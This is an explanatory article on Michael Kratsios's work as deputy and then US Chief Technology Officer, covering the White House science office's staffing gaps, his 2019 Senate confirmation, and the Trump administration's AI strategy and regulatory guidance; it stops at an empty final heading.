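# Michael Kratsios as US Chief Technology Officer, 2019–2021

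## How did a deputy technology officer come to lead the White House science office?

Michael Kratsios was the fourth Chief Technology Officer (CTO) of the United States, a White House official who works on national technology policy. He joined the White House as deputy CTO in March 2017. For most of the next two years, the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and coordinates research across the government, had no director. Kratsios did much of a director's work, and journalists called him the office's de facto head. During this time he chiefly promoted artificial intelligence (AI), quantum information science (the use of quantum physics for computing, communication and measurement) and 5G mobile networks. He continued this work as CTO after the Senate confirmed him on 1 August 2019, and left in January 2021 at the end of Donald Trump's first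 term.

### The office and its posts

Congress created OSTP in 1976, three years after Richard Nixon abolished the previous White House science office. The director advises the president on the scientific and technical aspects of issues that reach the top of government, evaluates the quality of the federal research effort, and helps the president coordinate it. The director also helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget, review agencies' proposed research spending. The director can influence policy but, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), a background report for Congress, has no direct authority over federal agencies or OMB.

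Federal law (42 U.S.C. 6612) requires the White House science office to have a director, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. The president may also appoint up to four associate directors, again with the Senate's consent, and may designate one of them as CTO. The CTO clause dates from 6 January 2017, two weeks before Trump's inauguration. The section does not mention a deputy CTO, and that post does not require a Senate vote.

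Barack Obama created the title of CTO in 2009, and three people held it under him. Aneesh Chopra, previously Virginia's secretary of technology, worked on opening up government data and on standards for electronic health records. Todd Park pressed agencies to publish more of their data and helped repair HealthCare.gov, the federal health insurance website, after its failed launch in 2013. Megan Smith, who came from Google, recruited engineers into government and promoted the teaching of computer science. Of the three, only Chopra was also an associate director of OSTP, a post that required Senate confirmation. The CTO's relationship to the OSTP director was unclear even then. John Holdren, who was OSTP director under Obama, told Congress in 2014 that the CTO did not report to him.

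Kratsios was never assistant to the president for science and technology in these years. A president can give someone this title, usually known as science adviser, without Senate approval. *The Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (Blevins, 2023) explains that it may bring more status and better access to the president than the directorship does. The science adviser also manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which agencies coordinate their research. Holdren had held both titles.

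### Kratsios's arrival and the empty office

Kratsios graduated from Princeton in 2008 with a degree in politics and a focus on Hellenic studies. He was chief financial officer of Clarium Capital, a hedge fund owned by the technology investor Peter Thiel, and later a principal at Thiel Capital and Thiel's chief of staff. Thiel had backed Trump in the 2016 election and advised him on technology. Kratsios had no scientific training and had not worked in government before.

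OSTP was losing staff when Kratsios joined in March 2017. Vice compared a staff roster from 27 March with one from Obama's time and found no CTO, no executive director for the president's council of outside science advisers, and nobody with "climate" in their job title. The budget and administration division was intact. Kratsios was the only person Trump had named to the CTO's office by then, according to the Benton Institute's *Is President Trump Eliminating the White House Science and Tech Office?*, and some of the president's advisers had recommended closing OSTP.

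The White House science office had grown to 135 people under Obama, but by the end of June 2017 it had 35, as Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, reported that July. The last scientists in its science division left at about the same time. Staffing then rose slowly. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *Trump Administration Fails to Appoint Science Advisor* put the staff at about 38 in the autumn. Popular Science's *House Science Committee members say President Trump’s lack of science advisers* gave a figure of 45 in January 2018, and Waldman (2018), in *Will Trump name a scientist?*, gave about 50 in February. Kratsios had told the *Wall Street Journal* in November 2017 that he wanted about 60, and by 30 April 2019 the office had 58.

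The comparison with 135 makes the fall in staff look somewhat worse than it was. OSTP has always borrowed people from other agencies and taken in fellows paid by someone else. The Congressional Research Service found that Obama's office began with about 30 such people and ended with about 70, while the staff on OSTP's own payroll stayed between 20 and 33 from 1996 to 2016. An office of about 60 is therefore close to the size of Obama's at the start. But the staff of 35 in mid-2017 was small by any recent standard, and the people who had left were largely the ones with scientific expertise.

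### Who held the director's powers

A week before he left office, Obama set the order of succession for the OSTP directorship. *Memorandum on Designation of Officers or Employees of the Office of Science* (Obama, 2017) lists the four associate directors first, then the chief of staff, deputy chief of staff and general counsel, but not the CTO or a deputy CTO. Trump had appointed no associate directors, and the duty went to Ted Wackler, the deputy chief of staff, a career civil servant who had served under earlier presidents. In July 2017, Eos described Wackler as acting director and Kratsios as the office's "current public face".

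Obama's memorandum let a president choose someone else, within the law, but Trump probably could not have chosen Kratsios. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vacancies Act* (2017), only three classes of people can temporarily fill a post that needs Senate confirmation: the first assistant to the vacant post, an official whom the Senate has already confirmed to another post, and a senior employee who worked in the agency for at least 90 days in the year before the vacancy began. As a deputy CTO, Kratsios was not the director's first assistant, the Senate had not confirmed him to any post, and he arrived two months after Holdren left.

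Wackler's authority as an acting official was temporary. Acting officials may normally serve for 210 days, or 300 if the post is vacant when a new president takes office. FAS calculated in *Some “Acting” Officials Will Soon Lose Authority* (2017) that the 300 days would end on 16 November 2017. From then on, if the president had not nominated anyone, no one could lawfully carry out a "nondelegable" duty, one that a statute or regulation reserves to the holder of the post. At OSTP the vacant post was that of the agency head, to whom such decisions would otherwise pass, according to Thomas (2018) in *Many Science Leadership Positions Remain Vacant After Trump’s First Year*.

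This may have changed little in daily work, because nearly everything in the director's statutory job is advising, evaluating or assisting, which staff can do without special authority. But the arrangement did become more informal. In February 2018 a White House official told Waldman that a "triumvirate" was running the office: Kratsios, Wackler and the general counsel, Rachael Leonard. Of the three, only Kratsios was not on Obama's list. That account describes Wackler as deputy chief of staff, no longer as acting director, as the law would lead one to expect. Kratsios never held the director's legal duties. Wackler held them until mid-November 2017, and after that nobody did, at least until August 2018, when Trump sent the Senate a nominee and the law again allowed an acting director.

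### What he did without the title

Every summer OMB and OSTP send agencies a memo on the research they should favour in their next budget requests. The law requires OSTP's director to help OMB with research budgets, and Holdren had signed the memos under Obama. Kratsios signed them in 2017 and 2018 with OMB's director, Mick Mulvaney, which is about the best evidence that he was doing a director's work.

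The two memos differ a good deal. *FY 2019 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2017) set out five areas. The first was military superiority, which covered missile defence, hypersonic weapons, a modern nuclear deterrent and autonomous systems. Domestic security came second. Machine learning and quantum computing appear only under the third area, prosperity, in an alphabetical list of six promising technologies that also includes biometrics and energy storage. The memo does not use the phrase "artificial intelligence". Energy and health were fourth and fifth.

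A year later, AI was near the top of the list. *FY 2020 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Mulvaney and Kratsios, 2018) again opened with security, but AI was now the first military technology listed. The second of the eight areas was leadership in AI, quantum information science and "strategic computing", which runs from small low-power devices to supercomputers. The third covered 5G, drones and self-driving cars. Manufacturing, space, energy, medicine and agriculture followed. Neither memo numbers its areas, so their order is only a rough guide to their rank. Since OMB controls the budget, both documents are better evidence of what the White House wanted than of Kratsios's own views.

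Under both memos, the government should pay for basic and early-stage research and leave the later stages to companies. In 2017 agencies also had to keep their plans budget neutral, so money for new priorities had to come from older ones. Policy experts told Eos at the time, in *White House R&D Priorities Differ from Its Budget Requests*, that some of the goals were laudable but that the White House's earlier budget proposals did not reflect them. They also objected that the 2017 memo ignored climate change and the environment. The 2018 memo has a passage on better weather prediction but nothing on climate.

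Kratsios also represented the United States abroad. OSTP led the US delegations to the G7 innovation and technology ministers' meetings in 2017 and 2018, and in March 2018 it negotiated the ministers' joint statement on AI. Kratsios said he led the 2018 delegation.

His most visible act of the period was a one-day White House summit on AI and American industry, held on 10 May 2018. More than 100 people came, including senior officials, academics, heads of industrial laboratories and people from companies starting to use AI. Google, Microsoft and Amazon took part (Vanian, 2018, *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force*). The guests met in groups, first on common problems such as research funding, training and regulation, and then by industry, from farming to finance.

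The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Summary of the 2018 White House Summit on AI for American Industry* (2018) includes the speech Kratsios gave there, which is the fullest statement of his views before he became CTO. He wanted government to fund research, open its data and laboratories to researchers, and otherwise stay out of the way. He argued that AI was in its infancy and that most of its benefits and dangers were still unknown, but that this was no reason to regulate early. He said the administration was "not in the business of conquering imaginary beasts". He accepted that some workers would lose their jobs and thought it wrong to wait for the market to solve the problem, so he favored apprenticeships and retraining. He also said that the 2017 memo had put machine learning and quantum computing among the government's research priorities for the first time in history, and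 the memo did include both, though well down the page.

At the summit Kratsios announced a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, made up of the government's most senior research officials. Its job was to advise the White House on research priorities shared by several agencies, improve the planning of federal AI research, consider partnerships with industry and universities, and find ways to open federal data and computing power to researchers. It first met in June 2018. By its second meeting, in November, Kratsios was one of its three chairs, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Update from the National Science and Technology Council Select Committee* (2018). He was still formally a deputy, while the other two chairs ran large research agencies. France Córdova directed the National Science Foundation, and Steven Walker directed DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced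 research agency. At the November meeting the members discussed how to update the Obama administration's 2016 national AI research plan.

### How far "de facto head" fits

The phrase fits the technology side of the office, where Kratsios set the direction, spoke in public and signed the papers. In his summit speech he called OSTP "my office". The phrase fits the rest of the office much less well, because the science division's staff do not seem to have seen him as their leader in 2017. A former member of the division told Eos that year that the staff had instructions to keep everything going as it was until a director came and set priorities. She also said she no longer knew whom to talk to.

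Kratsios also had limited access to the president. Government Executive's *Science in the Age of Trump*, published in spring 2018, described him as Trump's de facto science adviser without the influence of a real one. Holdren told the magazine he had heard that Kratsios was intelligent, energetic and keen for OSTP to matter, but that "without direct access, he doesn't have the clout to do it". Holdren thought Kratsios could not send the president a memo or get an appointment with him without help from someone who had access. Holdren had served a Democratic president, disliked Trump's policies and was relying on hearsay, but Kratsios's rank partly supports his account. Kratsios was a deputy assistant to the president, one step below the rank held by Holdren and by Megan Smith when she was CTO. Trump chose him as OSTP director and science adviser only for his second term, as Physics World's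 *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions* reported.

### The critics and the White House

Most critics faulted Trump more than Kratsios. They worried that no scientist was at hand if something went wrong. Neal Lane, Bill Clinton's former science adviser, told Waldman that the job can be quiet for years until a crisis comes, and that a president then needs someone he trusts to sort through conflicting advice. In November 2017, Democratic senators wrote to the White House that OSTP had lacked key leaders when hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck. News coverage routinely mentioned Kratsios's degree, usually in the first few lines, and some senators raised his background again in 2019.

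Democrats on the House science committee wrote to Trump in May 2017 and again in January 2018. In the second letter, which Popular Science printed in full, they cited a tweet in which he had used a cold New Year's Eve to mock global warming, which they took as evidence that he did not know weather from climate. They blamed a lack of expert advice for several decisions, including the plan to leave the Paris climate agreement, and said they were even more concerned about "an unforeseen catastrophe". They asked him to fill the directorship "as required by law" and to staff the office fully. The statute gave them some support, since it says there "shall" be a director, but it sets no deadline.

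A director might not have changed those decisions. Holdren told Eos that no scientist had been in the room when Trump decided on the Paris Agreement, but he would not assert that one would have made a difference. The argument about emergencies is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on what the president already believed.

The House Democrats do not seem to have received a direct answer. One of them, Don Beyer of Virginia, told Popular Science that the White House now replied to letters from Congress only if a committee chairman had sent them, and every chairman at the time was a Republican. An unnamed official told Eos in July 2017 that OSTP was still the coordinating office it had always been, and that its science work continued even though the science division's staff had left. He called talk of an empty science division "a little bit of splitting hairs" because it assumed that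 the office would keep Holdren's structure. He also said that a director might come within four to six weeks, but Trump took another year to name one.

In a March 2018 report on its first year in science, quoted by Government Executive, the White House claimed that a "robust" team was giving expert advice on some 18 subjects, from AI to infectious diseases and ocean science. OSTP had about 50 people at the time. The White House also cited a request for $151.2 billion in research and development spending, 2 percent more than the year before. Lane had called that budget "antiscience" because it contained cuts for many science agencies. The requested total could rise despite those cuts, so the increase did not really address his criticism.

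### Droegemeier's arrival

On 1 August 2018, Trump named Kelvin Droegemeier as his choice for OSTP director. Droegemeier was a meteorologist who studied severe storms and was vice president for research at the University of Oklahoma. He had sat on the board of the National Science Foundation under both George W. Bush and Obama, and scientists and senators of both parties praised the choice. A Senate committee approved him without opposition on 5 September, but the full Senate did not confirm him until 2 January 2019, by voice vote in a batch of last-minute nominations. Behrens (2019) reported in *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, Several Other Science Nominations Expire* that OSTP had by then been without a director for 712 days, by far the longest gap since 1976.

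Accounts differ on when Kelvin Droegemeier took office. *Droegemeier Officially Sworn In As OSTP Director* (2019), on the news site SpacePolicyOnline, reports that Vice President Mike Pence swore him in on 11 February. An encyclopedia entry, *Kelvin Droegemeier*, says he took the oath on 11 January and describes Pence's event as a ceremony a month later. The January date is more likely, because when Droegemeier appeared before a House committee on 24 July, AIP, the American Institute of Physics, wrote that he was almost seven months into the job. A government shutdown also kept him away from Washington for part of January.

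Kratsios now had a director above him at OSTP. Trump did not make the new director an assistant to the president, so the formal post of science adviser stayed empty, although an OSTP spokesperson had said that people would refer to the director as the president's science adviser. All four associate directorships were still vacant, and Trump had not yet nominated anyone for them.

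## How was Kratsios nominated, questioned and confirmed in 2019?

On 21 March 2019, about two months after Droegemeier took office, the White House announced that Trump would nominate Kratsios as an associate director of OSTP and make him CTO once he took up that post. The wording followed the 2017 law, which lets the president assign the CTO title. The Senate received the formal nomination on 4 April. The Congressional Record (2019) lists Kratsios only as the nominee for the associate director's seat that Patricia Falcone, an Obama appointee, had resigned, and does not mention the CTO title.

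Business and free-market groups backed Kratsios early. Americans for Prosperity's *Trump Administration Right to Nominate Michael Kratsios as Chief Technology Officer* (2019) came out on the day the nomination arrived. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised his judgment for "collaborative, bipartisan work" in *Letter in Support of Michael Kratsios as Chief Technology Officer*, addressed to the two leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, which handles OSTP nominations. He still waited almost sixteen weeks for a hearing.

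### The questionnaire

The official transcript, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Nominations to the National Transportation Safety Board, Federal Maritime Commission* (2023), includes the form that Kratsios, then 32, filled in for the committee as a nominee. He reported no campaign posts and no political contributions of $500 or more in the previous ten years. He listed 40 speeches and public conversations since May 2017, but he had never testified to Congress.

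Asked on the form for the three biggest challenges facing the agency, Kratsios put American leadership in emerging technologies first. To achieve it, he wanted OSTP to align agencies' research priorities, plan federal research spending better, and help turn discoveries in government laboratories into products. The second was regulation. He wanted regulations flexible enough for new uses of technology that still protected safety and civil liberties, and he thought OSTP could help agencies "draft, streamline, or remove" rules. The third was to give workers economic security as technology changed their jobs, through retraining and the government's new five-year plan for education in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM).

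All three are about technology and its effects on the economy. The question was about the whole office, which also advises on subjects such as climate and health, but he mentioned neither.

### The hearing

Kratsios shared his hearing on 24 July with six other nominees, three of them for the National Transportation Safety Board. The hearing began at 10:50, ten minutes before a series of votes on the Senate floor, and ended at 12:40. Only six of the committee's 26 members attended, and they came and went to vote. Both the chairman, Roger Wicker of Mississippi, and the senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell of Washington, asked how to pronounce his name.

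In his opening statement, Kratsios said he had "united OSTP around a clear mission" of American leadership in emerging technologies. He said the office had concentrated on a few that the president called the "Industries of the Future", such as AI, quantum information science and 5G. He credited his own leadership for the American AI Initiative, the national strategy that Trump had launched in February. He also said he had championed a presidential memorandum on radio spectrum and spearheaded a rural broadband initiative, the STEM education plan and a programme for testing commercial drones. He claimed a smaller role in the quantum research law of December 2018, saying he had worked with members of the committee to advance it.

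Kratsios claimed slightly more in his speech than he had in the questionnaire. He wrote on the form that he had "helped spearhead" the broadband initiative, but said in the speech that he "spearheaded" it. He also wrote that a CTO could "help chart the path" for American technology, but said in the speech that a CTO "can ultimately chart the path". His claim to have united OSTP is more believable for the technology team than for the science division, whose staff do not seem to have regarded him as their leader.

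The rest of the speech was about regulation and jobs. He said that when he worked in Silicon Valley, investors had too often decided whether to back a start-up based on red tape and uncertainty about the rules. He promised that the benefits of new technology would reach well beyond the coastal cities, and called workforce development "the heart of everything we do at OSTP".

Kratsios almost left the hearing without answering an individual question. Wicker asked all seven nominees to pledge to cooperate with the committee, and all said yes. The senators then questioned other nominees, mostly about Amtrak, pipelines and air safety. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut said staff had told him he was the last questioner and that the hearing would close when he finished. Cantwell returned from voting just in time to take over. Near the end, she asked Kratsios whether anyone had asked him a question,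 and he said no.

She had missed his testimony, she said, and asked for his top priorities. He again named AI, quantum information science and 5G, and briefly described what the government was doing in each. On 5G, he said OSTP wanted companies to build the networks "as quickly and as safely as possible".

Cantwell asked what he meant by safely, given the debate over Huawei, the Chinese maker of network equipment. Kratsios replied that the hardware in American networks had to come from places and companies the country could trust. She suggested this was hard when a company and its government believed in a "back door", a hidden way into the equipment. He agreed that it was "extraordinarily challenging". He said large carriers might find it easier because they had the resources to work out which equipment was suitable, but rural carriers would need help. Cantwell agreed, and said rural communities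 should not be left at the mercy of whoever offered them the technology. Neither proposed a specific measure or amount of money.

Kratsios never addressed her most critical point. In her opening remarks, she had warned that China would soon overtake the United States in research spending, while the administration kept asking for cuts to science outside defence, and said she wanted to hear from him how to change that. When she questioned him, the hearing was nearly over, and she did not raise the point again.

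WorkScoop's *U.S. CTO nominee Kratsios* reported that he had faced just one question. There were three counting Cantwell's follow-ups on Huawei, but the questioning was still very light.

### The written questions

Senators can also send a nominee written questions, known as questions for the record, which the committee prints with the answers. Cantwell gave her colleagues two days to submit them and asked the nominees to reply by 31 July. Kratsios received fifteen: two from Jerry Moran, a Kansas Republican, seven from Cantwell and six from Jon Tester, a Montana Democrat. They were much more probing than any he was asked at the hearing.

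Moran asked what OSTP was doing to replace old and insecure computer systems across the government. Kratsios pointed to a White House technology council, for which his office had coordinated a report with more than 50 actions for agencies, and said agencies had completed all of them. When Moran asked what else the committee should do about cyber-attacks, Kratsios described a plan for coordinating cybersecurity research but recommended nothing to the committee. Moran also asked about an OMB request for the public's views on which federal data would be most useful to AI researchers. Kratsios said agencies would use the replies to open up more data, within the limits of privacy and security.

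Cantwell wrote more bluntly, "Unlike prior Chief Technology Officers, you lack a scientific or technical background," and asked how he would compensate for it. Kratsios did not dispute this. He answered that he had spent his career "advising and investing in technology companies" and so understood what rules new technologies needed to succeed, and that he had already led the White House's technology work for more than two years.

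The second half of that answer is stronger than the first. According to his questionnaire, he started at an investment bank and then spent about four years as a compliance officer and finance chief, mainly at a hedge fund. Only his last job before government, as Thiel's chief of staff from 2014, involved regular work with venture capital funds. His two years in the White House were more relevant, though they didn't give him technical knowledge either. When Cantwell asked whose advice he would seek, he cited the experts on OSTP's staff and the people from industry, universities and non-profits whom he had brought to White House summits. This was probably the more important answer for someone without technical training, but he didn't identify any individuals.

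She also asked how the government should balance growth and security against the effects of new technology on society. Kratsios wrote that the AI initiative rested on the principle that the country must never use AI at the expense of civil liberties. He proposed to protect those liberties through consultation with outside groups, guidance to agencies on regulating AI, and research into AI that people can understand and trust. He did not propose any new legal right or name a use of AI that the government should forbid.

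Kratsios answered several of Cantwell's other questions in general terms. When she asked which new areas of science and technology the country should invest in, he gave the same three as before, arguing that they would support progress in other fields, such as self-driving cars and telemedicine. When she asked what the White House's AI committee had learned about workers who lose jobs to automation, he described training programmes and partnerships with industry but reported no findings.

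Tester pressed him on climate change. Kratsios listed technologies that could help limit it, including nuclear and renewable energy, greater efficiency and carbon capture, and noted that the Department of Energy was mainly responsible for developing them. Tester also asked how he had led federal work on such technologies since joining OSTP, and what he planned next. Kratsios quoted the two research priorities memos he had signed with OMB's director. He wrote that responsibility for future work "lies within the portfolio of the OSTP Director".

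This was a fair description of the office, since Droegemeier was now in charge, but a weak account of the previous two years. The passages he quoted are about domestic energy and shared research facilities, and neither mentions climate. The office had also had no director to hold the portfolio for most of that time.

Tester's remaining questions were about education. Kratsios wrote that increasing diversity, equity and inclusion in STEM was a central goal of the administration's plan. He favoured online teaching, AI tutors and a single searchable database of federal resources for teachers, which was still under discussion.

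### Out of committee without a vote

The committee never voted on Kratsios. According to WorkScoop, it had not scheduled a vote by the day of the hearing. On 1 August, eight days after the hearing and one day after his written answers were due, Majority Leader Mitch McConnell asked the Senate for unanimous consent to discharge the committee from three nominations, including Kratsios's, which would bring them straight to the floor. Any senator could have blocked this by objecting, but none did.

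The other two nominees were Robert Sumwalt and Jennifer Homendy of the National Transportation Safety Board, and they probably explain the hurry. Sumwalt's term was due to end on 9 August. At the hearing, Cantwell had complained that the White House sent his paperwork only that Monday, and had said she hoped to finish before the August break, which would halt Senate business until 9 September. Kratsios had no such deadline but was grouped with nominees who did. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2019) shows that the Senate confirmed dozens of nominees on the same day as Kratsios, but not the other four from the hearing.

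Reports differ on how the Senate confirmed Kratsios. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reported a "unanimous voice vote", and the Benton Institute's *Senate Confirms Michael Kratsios As New Trump Administration Chief Technology Officer* gave a similar account. Eggerton, in *Senate Confirms New Trump Administration CTO*, and Wicker, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Confirms Commerce Committee Presidential Nominations*, wrote that he was confirmed by unanimous consent.

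The Congressional Record (2019) for 1 August shows that, after the discharge, McConnell obtained unanimous consent for the Senate to vote on the three nominees together, immediately and without debate. The presiding officer then put the question, and the Senate confirmed them without a roll call. The only recorded votes that day were on a budget bill. Unanimous consent therefore brought Kratsios to the floor and kept the process short, but the Senate confirmed him by an unrecorded vote on all three nominees. Such a vote is usually called a voice vote, though the Record does not use the term. The Record does not show that every senator supported him, only that nobody objected, including Cantwell and Tester, who had the least reason to be satisfied with his answers.

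### Reactions, and an error about Chopra

Wicker said the week's confirmations would help "advance technological and scientific discovery". MeriTalk reported praise from three industry groups: the Consumer Technology Association, the Internet Association and BSA, which represents software companies. Manatos & Manatos' *Greek-American Kratsios Confirmed as United States Chief Technology Officer* (2019) noted that Kratsios was now the highest-ranking Greek-American in the administration.

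Kratsios was the second CTO whom the Senate confirmed, although MeriTalk, which counted him as the fourth CTO, wrote that he was the first to be confirmed. The Senate had already confirmed Aneesh Chopra, the first CTO, in 2009, and the Congressional Record (2009) lists him under the same office, associate director of OSTP. Chopra's confirmation was even quicker than Kratsios's and, unlike his, included a committee vote. Chopra had his hearing on 19 May and won the committee's unanimous support the next day, as Route Fifty's *Chopra moves one step closer to being federal CTO* (2009) reported, and the full Senate confirmed him on 21 May.

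### What confirmation changed

His daily work changed little. Eggerton said the new job was not a big jump, and Kratsios had told the senators that he was already doing the kind of work he would continue. He did not gain control of OSTP, and in the questionnaire he described the CTO's management role as supporting the director.

Confirmation mainly changed Kratsios's legal position and his obligations to Congress. As a deputy CTO, he had held a post that the White House could fill as it liked, but his new office was created by statute. Because the Senate had confirmed him, the president could also ask him under the Vacancies Act to fill another senior post temporarily. Trump did so in July 2020, making him an acting under secretary at the Pentagon.

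Kratsios had also promised the committee that he would testify when asked and answer requests for information on time, including those from members of the minority party. That was more than House Democrats had been getting in early 2018. *White House Names Michael Kratsios as Next Chief Technology Officer*, from the mechanical engineers' society ASME, had noted in the spring that this would be his first confirmation hearing, even though he had been the highest-ranking political appointee before Droegemeier arrived. The Senate was therefore questioning him in July 2019 about work he had started more than two years earlier.

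### The confirmations of 2025

The Senate held its first recorded vote on Kratsios in Trump's second term, confirming him as OSTP director by 74 votes to 25 on 25 March 2025. Several Democrats voted for him, and he had already cleared the committee with support from both parties, according to Quiñones (2025) in *Senate OKs science nominee, advances budget pick*. This time he was to lead the whole office, a post that Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Aide Who Will Lead AI Policy Wins Senate Confirmation* (2025) described as key to the administration's AI agenda.

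The CTO post had been empty since Kratsios left it in 2021, because Joe Biden did not appoint anyone. Trump nominated Ethan Klein, who had been a technology policy adviser at OSTP for nearly all of the first term and had since earned a doctorate in nuclear science and engineering at MIT. The Senate confirmed him in December 2025, nine months after his nomination, according to Nextgov's *Senate confirms Ethan Klein to be fifth US CTO* (2025). Like Kratsios in 2019, Klein was confirmed as part of a package of nominees, but this one went to a recorded vote and passed 53 to 43 with only Republican support, according to FedScoop's *Trump’s chief technology officer Ethan Klein confirmed by Senate*. Because senators voted on the whole package, the result is weak evidence of what they thought of Klein.

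## What did he do about artificial intelligence?

Much of the AI policy that Kratsios promoted as CTO was in place before the Senate confirmed him in August 2019. Trump had launched a national AI strategy in February, and the United States had backed a set of international AI principles in May. The largest missing piece was guidance for federal agencies on regulating AI in the private sector, which came out in final form only two months before he left office.

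### The strategy of February 2019

Executive Order 13859, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), created the American AI Initiative. Agencies that funded research had to treat AI as a priority in their budgets. All agencies had to look for data they could open to outside researchers, and six had to favour AI projects when allocating time on powerful computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 180 days to plan the government's part in setting technical standards. Agencies with education grants had to make AI a priority in existing fellowships and training programmes, with preference for American citizens. The government would also try to open foreign markets to American AI companies while keeping critical technology from rivals.

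The order provided no new money, and many of its instructions applied only "as appropriate". It was still a change of course, because less than two years earlier people in the administration had said they did not intend to write a national AI strategy, according to MIT Technology Review.

The order gave Kratsios some formal power, though it did not mention his post. He was one of the three chairs of the Select Committee on AI, who decided which agencies had to carry out the order.

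In May 2019, before Kratsios began his term, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles. Under these non-binding principles, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent and secure, and have someone accountable for it. Kratsios led the American delegation to the ministerial meeting in Paris, according to his official White House biography. The United States was one of 42 countries that signed up to the principles.

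### Guidance for regulators

Trump's order told OMB's director to work with OSTP's director and two White House policy councils on guidance for agencies about how to approach regulating AI. The guidance was due within 180 days, in August 2019. NIST met the same deadline for its standards plan, but OMB didn't publish a draft of its guidance until January 2020. OMB issued the final memorandum, M-21-06, on 17 November 2020, about 21 months after the order.

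Kratsios was the public face of the guidance, but it is unclear how much of it he wrote. He presented the draft at the CES technology show in Las Vegas and defended it in a Bloomberg article, *AI That Reflects American Values* (White House, 2020). In OSTP's press release, reprinted in Wright's *White House Proposes U.S. AI Regulatory Principles* (2020), he said the principles would reduce "regulatory uncertainty for America's innovators". His deputy, Lynne Parker, told reporters that, for example, the Department of Transportation would use the principles when writing rules for AI-powered drones, and the Food and Drug Administration would use them when reviewing medical devices, according to Axios' *White House pushes light-touch regulation for AI* (2020).

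In *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, OMB director Russell Vought (2020) told agencies to avoid actions that "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth". He reasoned that many uses of AI raise no new issues, so existing law may be enough, and that detailed technical rules would soon be out of date. He also argued that if regulators held AI to an "impossibly high standard", the public would lose the technology's benefits and the country might lose its lead. Agencies were therefore to compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, which might be worse, rather than with a perfect system.

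The memorandum covers only AI that companies and others use outside the federal government, and only "narrow" AI, which performs specialised tasks. It has ten principles:

| Principle | What agencies should do |
|---|---|
| Public trust | Promote reliable and trustworthy AI |
| Public participation | Let the public comment at every stage of rulemaking |
| Scientific integrity | Base rules on good evidence and explain an application's strengths and weaknesses |
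| Risk assessment | Decide which risks are acceptable instead of trying to remove them all |
| Benefits and costs | Weigh the full effects on society, including the cost of not using AI |
| Flexibility | Set goals for performance, not technical designs |
| Fairness | Consider whether AI increases or reduces unlawful discrimination |
| Disclosure | Consider whether people need to know when AI is in use |
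| Safety and security | Encourage safe design and guard against attack and misuse |
| Coordination | Work with other agencies to keep policies consistent |

Vought treated public trust mainly as something AI needed in order to spread, so a rule that prevented accidents could help the industry. He acknowledged that AI can discriminate but argued that it can also reduce discrimination caused by human judgment. He required agencies to consider both possibilities but did not prescribe a test for bias or tell them what to do if they found it.

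Vought went further on safety in an appendix, where he warned that an AI system may pursue its goals in ways people didn't intend and harm safety or civil rights. For riskier systems, he told agencies to consider backups, ways of limiting what the system could do when it failed, and how to detect and repair its errors. For less risky ones, they could settle for disclosure or consumer education, or do nothing. He also suggested alternatives to regulation, such as voluntary standards that industry helps to write and pilot projects with exemptions from existing rules.

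MIT Technology Review reported in January 2020 that agencies would have to explain to OSTP how each proposed AI rule met the principles, although OSTP could not block a rule. The final memorandum gave this job to OMB instead, which put enforcement outside Kratsios's office. OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) already reviewed important draft rules from most agencies, and now it also collected their AI plans.

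### For and against a light touch

Abigail Slater, a lawyer at Fox Corporation who had worked on technology policy in Trump's White House, welcomed the draft in *Will the White House's AI Policies Lead to Permissionless Innovation?*, an article in The Regulatory Review. She called it a clear win for "permissionless innovation", under which companies can release products without asking a regulator. She wrote that this approach had guided American technology policy for over two decades and would help the country in its race with China. She accepted that AI would eliminate jobs, citing estimates from 9 to 47 percent, and that a more populist White House might have tried to slow AI down. She explains the White House's choice well, but offers no evidence that lighter rules would speed up American AI.

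R. David Edelman, who directed a project on technology and national security at MIT, was more cautious. He told MIT Technology Review that OSTP was trying to build a "regulatory sieve," which he considered a reasonable form of quality control. He was especially pleased that the White House had named trustworthy AI as a goal.

Three weeks after the final memorandum, Alex Engler criticized it in Brookings' *New White House guidance downplays important AI harms*. He liked the memorandum's attention to risk and its preference for separate rules for each sector. But he thought Vought had said far too much about the dangers of regulation and too little about those of AI, such as discrimination, surveillance of workers and consumers, and decisions that people cannot understand or challenge. He thought the ten principles worked as a checklist that agencies had to complete before they could write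 a rule. He also doubted that OIRA's small staff knew enough about AI to review such rules well.

Engler's examples are the strongest part of his argument. Regulators already needed to decide how to handle self-driving cars, hiring software and medical devices that change as they learn from new data. Delay would leave old rules in place, and some companies could use algorithms to get around them. The memorandum's wording also supports him, since agencies "must" avoid needlessly hampering AI but "should consider" its effects on discrimination. Still, Vought did not forbid new rules and wrote that narrow, evidence-based ones could help American companies compete.

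Kratsios defended the approach by contrasting it with Europe's. On 20 February 2020, at the Hudson Institute event *America's Global Tech Leadership* (2020), he criticised a white paper the European Commission had published the day before. He said it "clumsily" sorted AI into high-risk and not high-risk, according to Nextgov's *White House Tech Chief Calls Europe's AI Principles Clumsy* (2020). He wanted a spectrum instead, since a drone and a diagnostic tool need different rules. He said that some uses of AI would require heavy scrutiny and that the United States was prepared to provide it.

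Aaron Cooper of the software group BSA replied that the white paper was only a basis for discussion and that both governments were trying to match rules to risk. Agustin Huerta of the technology company Globant said the United States cared too much about leading the industry and too little about protecting people from bias. He also thought the country could not regulate AI properly without stronger data laws. Kratsios had a point about the two categories, and the AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 has more than two. But he was comparing an early European proposal with American principles that did not assign any technology to a level of risk.

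### The government's own AI

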